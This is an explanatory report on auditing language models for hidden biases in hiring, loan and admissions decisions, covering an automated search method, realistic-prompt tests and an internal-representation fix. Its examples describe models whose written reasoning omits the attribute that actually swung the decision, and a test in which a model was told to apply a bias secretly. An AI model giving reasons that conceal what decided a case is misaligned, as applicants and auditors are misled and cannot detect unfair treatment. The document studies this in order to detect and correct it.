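An auditor still has to decide which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step. They were looking for attributes that change a language model's decisions but do not appear as reasons in the reasoning it writes before deciding. Their method works like this:

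1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might influence a biased person. It does not see any answers from the model under test.
2. Another language model rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third checks the pairs and discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways. This removed 42 percent of the candidates.
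3. The model under test judges the original applications. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers, the attribute is dropped, because it is not hidden.
4. The model then judges the pairs, starting with about 200 per attribute and doubling the number at each stage. McNemar's test, with a corrected threshold, decides which effects are significant. Attributes with little chance of reaching significance are dropped early to save money.
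5. Another language model reads the reasoning for the pairs in which the decision flipped. An attribute counts as hidden only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of them.

The researchers tested seven language models released in 2025 on 1,336 CVs for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 hidden effects, between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points in size and 3.4 on average. These are some of the larger ones:

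| Task | Attribute | Model | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Woman rather than man | Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.1 points |
| Hiring | Black rather than White | QwQ-32B | +5.1 points |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 points |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 points |
| Loans | Flawless English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 points |
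| Admissions | Woman rather than man | QwQ-32B | +6.0 points |
| Admissions | White-sounding name | Gemma 3 12B | −5.8 points |

Every hidden effect of gender favoured women, and every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models not to disadvantage these groups. The researchers tested only one occupation, and the effect of gender might be different in another, such as nursing.

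The findings on Spanish, English and tone are the best argument for automating the search, because an auditor using a standard list of protected attributes would not have tested them. The Spanish effect may still reflect bias related to ethnicity. In a smaller follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish to a CV raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German made little difference. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model.

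To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias secretly in 40 trials and openly in another 40. The method detected 34 of the secret biases, identifying the direction correctly each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It was less consistent at finding naturally occurring effects. In five repeated runs on loan applications with one model, it found the gender effect every time but the ethnicity effect only twice.

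About a third of the published confidence intervals include zero, which seems to conflict with the significance tests. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals as if the two versions of each application were unrelated, which loses the precision gained by pairing them. The exact effect sizes call for more caution. When the researchers had three new sets of pairs written for the same attribute, the estimated effects of being a woman on one model's hiring decisions were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

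### Reasons that leave out what decided the case

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It didn't cite religion in either answer. When it rejected the applicant, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem; when it approved the applicant, it said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 pairs of applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped.

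Another pair of applications described a 55-year-old janitor with an income of \$156,564 who wanted to borrow money for a motorcycle. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the model described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it listed him as African American, the model described the same income as a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation would look sensible to a loan officer who saw only that one. An applicant given the first explanation would not learn that ethnicity had influenced the decision.

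Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such attributes much more often. It mentioned one racial attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it added that the attribute was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method tends to count such remarks as citing the attribute, so it may leave a real bias off the list of hidden effects. Grok's short list is therefore weak evidence that it was fairer than the other models.

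An openly stated bias can also be much larger than a hidden one. In a hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the method excluded this effect because the model cited English in 79 percent of its reasoning. A fairness auditor would want to see both kinds of bias.

### Hiring prompts closer to real use

Paired tests can also miss bias when they are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs with different names and told them not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, this instruction reduced bias almost to zero, as earlier researchers had found.

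The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. With one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

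The effects were hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when they were also instructed to be highly selective. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt the employer uses, and retest whenever it changes.

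Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the indicated race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either as a factor, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

### Changing the model's internals

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to define a direction $u$ associated with race. They then replaced each internal list $v$ with

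$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

where $v\cdot u$ measures how far $v$ lies along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If the White average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2. A CV at 2.7 moves down to 2, and one at 1.2 moves up to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. They did the same for gender.

In four models with published weights, this reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, while the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

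The models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, such as Morehouse, over those linked to colleges such as Emory, probably because they inferred race from the college. The researchers had used a separate set of invented texts to find the direction that represented race inside the models, and removing it greatly reduced the college effect. This suggests that the colleges' reputations were not the main cause. The experiment requires access to a model's internals, so someone who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot run it.

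### What an outside test can miss

An automated search for attributes finds only those that the proposing model generates. It also tests one attribute at a time, so if living in a certain district helps older applicants and harms younger ones, the flipped decisions can cancel out in McNemar's test.

A paired test that varies only ethnicity would miss a penalty on a district where most people belong to a minority, as would a search for counterfactuals. An auditor can vary the district instead, but then needs to know who lives there and whether the penalty matches real differences in default rates. A paired test also cannot reveal that a label such as cost is a poor measure of illness.

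The pairs may be unrealistic. In the loan example about religion, the software gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia. A model may react to the odd combination rather than to the religion. Changing a name can also suggest a different age or social class, so an auditor should try many names and several ways of indicating the same attribute.

All of these methods are limited by what outsiders can access. Outsiders may not be able to submit invented defendants to COMPAS, which leaves them with imitation. To show a racial gap, both imitation and subgroup testing need data on race, which American lenders usually lack. Alu and colleagues point out that outside audits can find the symptoms of bias but miss its cause, and propose that developers keep a record of the data, the model's versions and each decision. These records would meet part of Kleinberg and colleagues' condition,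 but only if investigators could see them.

Finally, a real difference may be justified. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of an attribute and leave it to others to judge whether the effect is unfair. An employer might reasonably prefer good English for a job that involves writing reports. A bank has a less obvious reason to favor formally written loan applications, unless applicants who write that way are also more likely to repay, which a paired test cannot show.
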